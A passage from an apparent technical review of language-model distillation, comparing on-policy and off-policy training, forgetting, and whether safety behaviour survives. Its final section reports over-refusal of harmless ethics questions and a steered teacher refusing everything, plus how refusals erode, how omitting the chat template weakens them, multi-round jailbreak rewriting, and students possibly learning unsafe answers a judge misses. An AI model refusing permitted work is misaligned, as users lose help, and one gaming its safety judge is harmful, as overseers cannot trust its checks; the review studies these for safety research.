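| Forward KL, student text | 67.0 | 55.7 |
| Reverse KL, teacher text | 5.7 | 46.0 |
| Reverse KL, student text | 69.3 | 59.3 |

The usual on-policy combination, reverse KL with student text, scored highest here by about a point. Reverse KL with teacher text failed badly at the lower rate, partly because of how the teacher sampled its responses. When Piskorz and colleagues raised the teacher's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1, the score for reverse KL with teacher text rose from 5.7 to 27.0, while that for forward KL with teacher text hardly changed.

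Learning rate had the largest effect on how much the student forgot, and the source of the text had much less. On seven tests outside the training tasks, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. With forward KL, the student could learn the task at the lower rate with little forgetting. If researchers use a different learning rate for each method, they can therefore easily blame the method for forgetting that the learning rate caused.

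To test intermediate kinds of text, Piskorz and colleagues blended the two models at every token:

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \;\propto\; \pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\;\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

A value of $\lambda = -1$ gives teacher text and $\lambda = 1$ gives student text. Beyond those values, the method exaggerates the favoured model's preferences, with a cap that keeps implausible tokens from taking over. For the prefix "The first step is to" in the arithmetic example, the probabilities would be:

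| $\lambda$ | "multiply" | "add" |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (exaggerated teacher) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1 (teacher) | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 1 (student) | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 2 (exaggerated student) | 0.08 | 0.90 |

On three-number Countdown puzzles, forward KL scored above 80% across this whole range. Reverse KL did well at the lower learning rate when the text leaned towards the student and poorly when it leaned towards the teacher. At the higher rate it was unstable and sometimes collapsed.

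Runs with similar final scores can train very differently. When trained with forward KL on its own text, the Llama student went through a stage of writing near-randomly on the science and medical tasks. By steps 10 to 20, its next-token distributions late in a response had spread over almost the whole vocabulary. The teacher's distributions were just as spread out at those positions, so the KL between them was small and the loss was low even though the text was gibberish. The student then improved from the start of the response towards the end, because better openings gave the teacher prefixes it could continue sensibly. Developers who use forward KL on student-generated text should track entropy as well as the loss, and read some of the rollouts.

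*OPD Before RL* (2026) also found that forward KL worked better than reverse KL on student-generated text, using science questions graded against rubrics. Forward KL gave higher scores at most checkpoints and higher entropy at all of them. The two versions also estimated the divergence differently, so this is only partial support for forward KL.

### Where student text helped

Piskorz and colleagues also tested the Countdown students on harder puzzles, with four numbers instead of three. Students trained on text closer to their own distribution scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on teacher-like text, with either direction of KL.

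The benefit did not reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of RLVR on four-number puzzles, the best students were ones that had trained on teacher text, even though their rewards had started near zero. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. These results are rewards on training problems, not scores on a separate test, but they suggest that developers who plan to use RLVR should compare students after that stage, since earlier rankings can be misleading.

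Training on text generated by the student can also keep it from picking up an unwanted behavior of the teacher. Piskorz and colleagues prompted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher to reason only in Spanish and distilled it into a 1.5-billion-parameter student whose prompt contained no such instruction. They then used GPT-5 to classify the language of 1,000 responses from each student. The student trained with reverse KL on its own text still wrote mostly in English, while those trained with the other combinations of divergence and text source switched almost completely to Spanish.

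Their explanation is that the student's text starts in English, where even a teacher told to use Spanish gives some probability to English continuations. Reverse KL allows the student to keep its probability on those continuations, while forward KL penalises it for giving too little to the Spanish ones. Teacher text is already in Spanish, so the student learns the habit from it under either loss. Each combination had only one run, and writing in a particular language is much easier to notice than most habits.

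The study's main limits are that no student had more than 1.5 billion parameters and that the Llama teachers' responses averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. In a test with longer mathematics solutions, averaging 622 tokens, reverse KL on student text at the lower learning rate gave the highest accuracy. But the students started at 53.1%, and all their best scores were between 53.3% and 59.0%. The team ran each condition once and used the test itself to pick the best checkpoint.

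### How both sets of results can be right

The experiments start at different points in training. Piskorz and colleagues began with students new to the task and trained them on a few thousand short responses. The Qwen team and Thinking Machines began with students that had already learned much of what they could easily learn from teacher text. If performance rises logarithmically with the number of teacher responses, the first 100,000 help far more than the next 100,000, so student text can be the more efficient choice late in training even if it isn't at the beginning.

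Output length probably matters too, because errors have little room to build up in 100 tokens and more in a competition solution, which can run to thousands. Results on the longer mathematics test and the harder Countdown puzzles both suggest this, although neither involves outputs nearly as long as a modern reasoning trace.

The comparisons also differ in what they vary. Thinking Machines changed the source of the text, the loss and the teacher all at once, which is reasonable for choosing between complete recipes. Piskorz and colleagues held the loss and the teacher fixed, which is necessary to tell whether a gain comes from training on text the student generated. They found that on short tasks, most of the gain doesn't come from the student's text.

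None of these studies settles the question for large students generating long responses. That would require a comparison in which the same teacher supplies both the off-policy text and the on-policy scores, each method uses its own best loss and learning rate, and both get equal compute.

### How released models order the stages

Qwen uses two distillation steps for its six smaller models. The student first trains on teacher responses written both with and without a long chain of reasoning, which teaches it to switch between the two modes. It then writes its own responses in either mode and learns to match the teacher's distributions. Qwen reports that this takes a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process used for its largest models.

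That four-stage process also begins with text from another model, QwQ-32B, which generated the first reasoning examples. The Qwen team kept this stage small to leave room for reinforcement learning to improve the model. The third stage returns to SFT, partly on reasoning that the model generated after the second stage.

More recent models use on-policy distillation to merge expert models into one. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used SFT and then reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agentic tasks. A single model then learned from all the experts by minimising reverse KL on text it generated itself. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026) was trained in a similar order, according to independent research notes on its report: SFT, then reinforcement learning to produce nine experts, then on-policy distillation from several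 teachers.

| Model | Earlier stages | Purpose of on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 models | Off-policy distillation | Make a small model more like a large one |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT, then reinforcement learning, for each expert | Combine the experts |
| Kimi K3 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for nine experts | Combine the experts |

Li and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among other models post-trained with on-policy distillation. Nvidia also used it to train Nemotron-Cascade 2, with teacher models for several fields. Zhao and colleagues recreated the mathematics part of Nvidia's distillation step, starting from the checkpoint just before it. The student's average on four competition tests rose from 67.1 to 74.1, just below the teacher's 74.4.

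Merging experts is a favourable case for on-policy distillation. DeepSeek's experts were all trained from one base model, so their predictions probably match the student's on most tokens, and the Nemotron pair had an overlap of 89%. The predictions of a small student and a much larger teacher from another training pipeline may match far less often, so the success of these models is weak evidence that on-policy distillation works between poorly matched models.

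### Why teacher text often comes first

On-policy distillation cannot teach a student behaviour that never appears in the student's own text. If the student has never produced a long chain of reasoning, its rollouts will contain none for the teacher to score. SFT can add new behaviour directly. Thinking Machines describes SFT as making new tokens possible and reverse KL as then selecting among them.

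Li and colleagues tested whether SFT before on-policy distillation helps, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. One student went straight to on-policy distillation, while the other first went through SFT on 200,000 teacher responses. The second student started with a much higher overlap with the teacher, trained more smoothly and stayed ahead to the end. But it had also seen far more data, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the order from that of the extra responses.

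By contrast, the SFT stage that lowered Semi-OPD's scores barely changed the overlap, which rose from 62.5% to 62.9% for one pair and from 62.5% to 63.1% for another. An initial SFT stage seems worthwhile when it brings a base model much closer to the teacher, but it can be useless or even harmful when the student already writes well and the overlap hardly changes.

Starting with off-policy training may not make up for a poor match between student and teacher. On their low-overlap pairs, Zhao and colleagues found that on-policy training ended at about the same accuracy whether or not the student had first trained on teacher text.

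A better starting point can also reduce the compute needed for on-policy training. Thinking Machines found that small batches were enough when the teacher's behaviour was already within the student's range, but that training needed much larger ones otherwise.

### A decision procedure

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. The thresholds come mostly from work on mathematics, so in other fields they are starting points for a small trial.

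1. **Check access to the teacher.** With text alone, use SFT on the teacher's responses, and consider having the student rewrite them if it loses other abilities. With the teacher's weights, every method is open, although different tokenizers add work.

2. **Read some student responses.** A few hundred are enough to show whether the student finishes its answers, uses the right format and sometimes succeeds. If it is a base model or its answers are mostly unusable, start with SFT on teacher text and repeat this check afterwards. If it already writes well, don't assume that it needs this stage.

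3. **Train an off-policy baseline.** Use SFT or forward KL, and try at least two learning rates before blaming teacher text for forgetting. Avoid reverse KL on teacher text. For short answers, this baseline may be all the developer needs. Its scores at several dataset sizes also show how much another batch of teacher text is likely to add.

4. **Measure the overlap on student responses.** If the top-64 overlap is below about 64%, use stored responses from the original student. Above about 69%, fresh text is worth a trial. Zhao and colleagues tested no pair between these values, so a developer whose models fall there should try both.

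5. **Set the response length.** Start with a limit of a few thousand tokens, because the teacher's scores become less reliable in longer responses. If responses keep growing during training while accuracy stalls, lower the limit or switch to stored student text.

6. **Compare the costs of the next gain.** Add up generation, teacher scoring and student updates for each option, including any teacher text that still has to be written. On the Nemotron pair, fresh and stored student text both averaged 74.1, but the stored version took 4.5 times less training time. When accuracy is this close, the cheaper method is the better choice.

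Suppose a developer has an instruction-tuned student, the teacher's weights and 50,000 existing teacher responses. The off-policy baseline scores 40% when trained on 25,000 of the responses and 44% when trained on all 50,000. If each doubling of the data keeps adding four points, the next four will take another 50,000 responses, and the four after that another 100,000. The overlap is 75%, so a short on-policy run is worth trying now. If it adds four points for less than the cost of generating and training on 50,000 more responses, the developer should switch. If the overlap were 60%, the trial should use stored student responses instead.

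## Checking for lost capabilities

Training that improves a student on its target task can weaken abilities it already had. Scores on the target task do not measure this forgetting, and people may miss it in casual conversation because polished answers can hide mistakes.

### Style without accuracy

Gudibande and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. But accuracy on Natural Questions fell:

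| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. From the broad conversations, the students had mostly learned the form of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. That is close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. In one example, a student explained a reinforcement learning algorithm with an overview, a list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong. Raters without expertise can easily miss such errors.

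The last row shows that teacher text can raise factual accuracy on the kind of question it covers. Adding more of the broad conversations did not help.

The later reasoning students from DeepSeek and OpenThoughts did improve on tests that give no credit for style, but they trained on full worked solutions and started from stronger base models. Researchers still disagree about how much of such a gain is new ability. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on just 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests that the student mainly learned a format. The survey also covers arguments that SFT can extend what a model can solve.

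A test early in training can exaggerate the loss of capabilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that when models train on examples of long reasoning, their performance in other areas first falls, then recovers and eventually passes the original model's. However, a student that is too weak may not generalise at all.

### What to test

| Ability | Test | How failure appears |
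|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | Competition problems, sorted by difficulty | Short answers hold up while hard problems fall |
| Instruction following | Prompts with checkable constraints, such as a word limit | The content is right but the format is wrong |
| Factual accuracy | Short questions with known answers | Answers are confident and false |
| Harder variants | The target task with an extra step or number | Accuracy drops sharply outside the trained version |
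| Repeated sampling | Ten or more attempts per problem | Extra attempts solve few additional problems |

Some failures appear only when a prompt requires both a new skill and an old one. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised correctness on mathematics problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model failed to follow formatting instructions. General capability scores fell by an average of 33.2 points across the experiments.

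Factual tests should include names similar to those in the training data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that models forget more when new facts are about entities that overlap with ones they already know. A measure of drift reached about 11% when the new facts used ordinary names and about 5% when they used random strings instead.

Repeated sampling can distinguish between students with the same single-attempt score. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose one student has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on average with one attempt. With ten attempts, the first solves about 99.9% of the problems on average, while the second still solves 50%.

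### When chat answers damage mathematical reasoning

In 2026, researchers trained students on other models' answers to the everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset. They used LoRA on several student–teacher pairs and tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores mostly held steady on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs only a one-token answer. Some students did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which need long reasoning, and scores fell most on the hardest problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

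Qwen students lost accuracy even after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students, so the simplest explanation, that students were imitating weaker models, cannot account for all the losses. A line fitted across the student-teacher pairs also predicted a substantial loss when student and teacher were equally good.

The perplexity of the teacher's answers predicted the damage only weakly, and training on lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher did much less harm even though the lists had higher perplexity. These results are some evidence against the possibility that surprising text causes the damage by pushing the weights in erratic directions.

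The researchers also tested whether training acts like random noise in the weights, which would damage the student in every context. They trained the student on an equal mix of its own answers, labelled "mode A" in the prompt, and the teacher's answers, labelled "mode B". Afterwards, the student reasoned as well as before in mode A but worse in mode B.

They concluded that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning and is bad at using it. Style here means habits such as how a model breaks up a problem, what it writes down and when it checks its work. Qwen models, for example, usually set out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, and they stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Several results fit this explanation:

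- A little training on chat answers that the student had written before distillation usually restored its performance, even though those answers had nothing to do with the tests.
- Beginning a response with text from the original Qwen model helped the distilled Qwen student much more quickly than it helped Llama models.
- Qwen3 students kept more of their ability when they trained with their separate reasoning mode switched off and then used it in the test.
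- Showing the student examples of the teacher's answers during training, then removing them for the test, prevented much of the loss in some students but not in others.

The quick recovery is the strongest evidence, and it shows that most of the ability was still there, since a few unrelated chat answers could hardly teach olympiad mathematics from scratch. It is weaker evidence about style, because the definition of style is broad enough to include useful skills. For example, a student that stops checking its work has changed its style but also lost a skill that helped it solve problems. Recovery was also not universal, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama student remained partly impaired after full fine-tuning.

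De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found a similar effect with the content of the training text held nearly fixed. They took GPT-4.1's responses on a chosen theme and had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite them. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA when it trained on its own rewrites. Training on rewrites from Anthropic's stronger Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while rewrites from a larger Qwen model preserved it about as well as the student's own. Similarity to the student's own writing therefore seems to matter more than the teacher's ability. But the student learned the target behaviour more strongly from GPT-4.1's rewrites, so its own rewrites may have done less harm partly because it learned less from them.

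### The case that on-policy data reduces forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared SFT with RLVR on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The new tasks were mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the SFT data included solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best available trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on six tests of older abilities. At similar accuracy on the new task, SFT caused much more forgetting than RLVR.

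They found that forgetting depended closely on how far the trained model $\pi$ had moved from the original model $\pi_0$ on the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

A curve fitted to this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

They say this happens because RLVR can only reinforce responses the model already writes. Suppose the original model solves a problem correctly by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong the rest of the time. Keeping only its correct responses gives 75% A and 25% B. This is the closest distribution to the original that is always correct, with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = 0.92$. SFT on a teacher that always uses method B would move the model to a distribution with a KL of 2.30.

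Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution. The proof measures closeness by KL in the opposite direction from their forgetting formula, but that direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment.

On this account, fixed text is safe if it stays close to what the original model would write. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off, even though this is off-policy training.

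In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen students with up to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Negative drops are small improvements.

| Training task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop on other tasks | RLVR: gain | RLVR: drop on other tasks |
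|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

After SFT on Countdown, the student's win rate on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to mode-seeking. In their simplified model, the student's distribution has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, takes probability from the old peak to cover the new target, while reverse KL, which corresponds to RLVR, moves the new peak and leaves the old one mostly intact. If the distribution has only one peak, forward KL causes slightly less forgetting than reverse KL, so the explanation depends on two peaks being a good description of a language model.

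Students still forgot badly after SFT on their own correct answers when they had written those answers before training. They forgot much less when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The correlation between forgetting and distance from the original model was 0.52, a weaker relationship than in *RL's Razor*.

### How much of the gap comes from the learning rate

Both papers compare SFT with reinforcement learning, which changes the objective and the feedback as well as the source of the text. When Piskorz and colleagues varied the source separately, the learning rate affected forgetting much more than the source did.

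*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited the earlier experimental settings with lower learning rates and smaller batches. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning tool use gained 1.03 points less on the new task, equivalent to one of the test's 97 examples, but lost 9.27 points less on older abilities. The Llama student trained on MMLU had shown the largest drop in Chen and colleagues' experiments. With different SFT settings, it matched RLVR's gain with essentially no forgetting.

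Smaller batches help because a low learning rate needs more updates. Two passes through 12,000 examples give about 188 updates with a batch size of 128, but 1,500 with a batch size of 16. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate, which reduced forgetting but left the student short of its target even with more passes, but that test used the student's own earlier answers instead of the larger model's.

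Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the gap in *RL's Razor*, which tested five learning rates and four batch sizes for SFT. The lowest rate was 10⁻⁵, though, and lower ones might have narrowed the gap.

Joshi and colleagues also tested SDFT (unrelated to the rewriting method of the same name described earlier), from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). It is an on-policy form of self-distillation whose teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also sees a reference answer. Models trained with it kept older abilities over a wider range of settings than models trained with SFT, but they too could forget a lot when the researchers chose settings based only on the new task. On-policy training thus seems to make heavy forgetting less likely, but models can also avoid heavy forgetting without it.

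The learning rate might also explain part of the 2023 result on factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues report a rate of 0.002, 40 times the higher rate that Piskorz and colleagues tested.

### Repairing a company assistant

Thinking Machines tried to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of its internal documents while preserving the model's ability to follow instructions. To protect that ability, it mixed the documents with chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written. It then ran on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

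| Model | Questions about documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| Then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model's score on questions about the documents rose by five points in the last stage, even though that stage contained none of them. The model probably already had some of the knowledge but had become worse at using it in answers. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

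Thinking Machines also trained Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered chat answers. On average such training should change nothing, but the IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company attributes this to finite batches, which never match the model's distribution exactly and so still produce an update. After that update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the stored answers, and training becomes increasingly off-policy.

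This is plausible, but the stored answers should also limit the drift, because on average they pull the student back towards the original model. Random errors from each batch would then keep the student moving around near the original model, and higher learning rates would make it move further away. That fits Thinking Machines' observation that a declining learning rate stopped the score from falling indefinitely.

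The chat-answer experiments gave the opposite result. Self-training caused little or no damage, and it repaired students that had learned from another model. The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. An intact model has little to gain from its own answers, so random drift can only hurt it, while a damaged student benefits from being pulled back towards its original behaviour.

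The training and tests differed too. The chat-answer experiments mainly used LoRA, and a small amount of data was enough for the repair. Thinking Machines used a learning rate it had chosen for teaching new documents. It also measured instruction following, whereas the repairs mostly concerned mathematics. On IFEval, with 200 prompts and a score near 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the chat-answer experiments could have missed a small drop. Neither set of experiments separates the effects of these differences.

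### Remedies, from cheapest to most expensive

The remedy that takes the least effort is to test older abilities while choosing the learning rate, batch size and checkpoint. Joshi and colleagues add the change on the new task to the average change on older tasks and pick the highest total. A checkpoint that gains 20 points on the new task and loses an average of 10 on the older ones has a total of 10, while one that gains 19 and loses 1 has a total of 18. A developer can instead set a maximum acceptable loss on the older tasks and pick the checkpoint with the largest gain on the new task that stays within that limit. A small sample of the older tests is usually enough to make this choice.

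If the student has already lost abilities, a short round of SFT on answers it wrote before distillation may restore them, but could also undo the distillation. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments with Qwen3-32B, training on such answers after distillation restored GPQA accuracy but weakened the behaviour the model had learned from the teacher's text.

Mixing the student's own answers into training from the start worked better, recovering most of the lost accuracy while keeping the new behaviour. Answers from a Sonnet model to the same prompts did not restore the GPQA score, so the benefit did not come just from adding general chat data. Thinking Machines likewise found that Qwen3-8B's own answers preserved its chat ability better than Qwen3-32B's did. Generating the extra text and training on it takes more compute, but it may allow faster training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026)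 found that low learning rates need many more steps, while replaying earlier training data allows a high rate without much forgetting.

Having the student rewrite the teacher's responses takes more generation, because it covers the whole training set. Chen and colleagues generated new student answers before each pass, which repeats that generation every time.

On-policy distillation from the original model usually takes the most compute, but it is more practical than on-policy distillation from an outside teacher because the developer already has the original model's weights and that model's tokenizer matches the student's.

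## Checking whether safety behaviour survived

A student model can also stop refusing harmful requests, and tests of mathematics or instruction following will not detect this. Most studies measure refusals with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. They use another model to judge the answers.

The risk depends on the purpose of the distillation. Distillation meant to teach safety may teach less of it than expected. Training on harmless tasks may weaken refusals the student already had. The student may also learn a skill from the teacher without the safeguards that restricted its use.

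### Distillation meant to teach safety

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version that takes this reasoning from other models:

1. The teacher receives a prompt with the relevant policy, and writes its reasoning and a response.
2. A judge model, Llama-3-Guard-8B, filters out unsafe responses.
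3. The student trains on the rest with SFT, seeing the prompt but not the policy.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that the same judge considers safe.

The study combined seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer, even after reinforcement learning. The filter may be part of the reason, since it removes a weak teacher's harmful responses before the student is trained on them.

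Smaller teachers reduced the student's usefulness more than larger ones did. When the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter student's scores on general tests (GSM8K and part of MMLU) fell by 48% to 57%. A developer who compared teachers on safety alone could miss this loss.

The distilled reasoning did help against attacks. In one test, an attacking model rewrote harmful requests for up to eight rounds. Its success rate fell from 88% to 68% against a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, and from 68% to 18% against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

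The students were inconsistent, however. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe response produced a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe responses were also closer to what the original student would have written. Pathmanathan and Huang tried selecting, from each set of eight, the response whose internal activations were least like those of the original student. This cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered GSM8K scores by 7.6% and MMLU scores by 11.4%. All these results depend heavily on one judge model, Llama-3-Guard, which filtered the data, supplied the reward and scored the tests. The students may therefore have learned to give unsafe responses that it fails to detect.

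In on-policy distillation, the safety teacher can be an altered copy of the student. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's activations over 160 harmful instructions and over 160 harmless ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the activations at one layer makes the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests.

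A student that copied this teacher completely would be useless. SafeSteer therefore restricts the loss to a set $\mathcal{S}$ of 50 tokens that the steering most consistently makes more likely, including words such as "Sorry" and "illegal". At each prefix, the loss is

$$\sum_{v\in\mathcal{S}}\pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

This stage uses 100 prompts, all harmful, and the student writes eight responses to each. The table gives averages over seven safety tests and five tests of general ability.

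| Student | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.91 | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 1.48 | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 4.06 | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 3.54 | 63.64 | 63.18 |

(The seven scores behind the 1.48 actually average 1.60.) The benefit is clear for the Qwen students but small for the Llama ones. BFPO, a preference-training method that used the full safety dataset, brought Llama-3-8B down to 2.49% with almost the same general ability.

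Restricting the loss seems to protect other skills. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 44.92 on mathematics and programming with the restricted loss, and 41.05 with the full vocabulary. But the method depends on choosing the right tokens. When Li and colleagues chose them using text from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, the list filled up with paragraph breaks, and attack success on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

None of the twelve tests checks whether the students refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, an obvious risk when the teacher refuses everything. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary requests, win rates fell by only 0.9 to 2.0 points, so the students were still answering most of them. The main comparison also lacks a student trained with SFT on the steered teacher's refusals, so it shows that an on-policy method can work, but not that it works better than an off-policy one.

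### Training that erodes existing refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three students on Dolly-15k, a set of harmless instructions with human-written answers. Half of the loss came from those answers and half from forward KL to a larger teacher from the same model family.

They also tested the same content with and without a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's text from the assistant's. The main tests always used the template, as a deployed assistant normally would.

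The most useful comparison is with other students trained on the same data with plain SFT and no teacher. The table shows attack success rates in percent. It leaves out two other tests, where the SFT results appear to be in different units from the rest.

| Student and test | Original | SFT, non-chat | SFT, chat | Distilled, non-chat | Distilled, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
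| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 28.7 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

In chat format, training on harmless instructions weakened refusals in every row, with or without a teacher. Using a teacher clearly weakened them further for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench, but changed the results in the other four rows by about two points or less.

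Distillation without the chat markers usually did less harm and left the model's refusal direction almost unchanged. For Gemma, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.99 after non-chat distillation and 0.53 after chat distillation, where 1 means no change. But the students learned less. Their scores for overlap with reference answers rose from 20–22 to about 24–25, compared with 29–30 after chat distillation.

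The protection also weakened when the user left out the chat template. The Gemma student distilled without it had an attack success rate of 19% on SORRY-Bench with the template and 41% without. The original Gemma's rates were 16% and 20%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the template, so testing only with it can miss much of the damage.

Budathoki and colleagues' own results don't fit well with their conclusion that the student's template is the main cause. SORRY-Bench attack success was 18% when only the Gemma student used the chat template, and reached 51% only when the teacher used it too.

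Refusals can weaken even when a student is trained on a safe teacher's responses to harmful prompts. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve refusals outside English. They used LoRA to train three students on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

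The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The first three columns of results below show this percentage for the students, and the last three show their accuracy on school arithmetic.

| Student | Unsafe: before | After all responses | After simple refusals only | GSM8K: before | After all responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
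| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, while the increase for Llama was within random variation. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave 19.8%, so LoRA was not the cause. No learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0002 improved safety overall.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the decline in safety to "boundary" responses, which engage carefully with a sensitive topic instead of refusing outright. A judge model classified a third of the teacher's responses this way. A student could learn from them to engage with dangerous prompts without learning where the teacher stops. Training only on simple refusals made two students safer than before, which supports this explanation, but that dataset was also smaller, so part of the benefit may come from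 less training. Arithmetic performance fell with both datasets.

### Privacy, stereotypes and harmful explanations

Other safety behaviour can change in different directions from refusals. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared released reasoning models with instruction-tuned models. These are percentages for the distilled group:

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
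|---|---|---|
| Safety score on harmful prompts (higher is better) | 80 | 20 |
| Personal details leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 |
| Personal details leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions encouraging general bias | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |

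The distilled models protected private details better, but they gave more stereotyped answers and refused many more harmless ethics questions. A single safety score would not show that some behaviours improved while others got worse.

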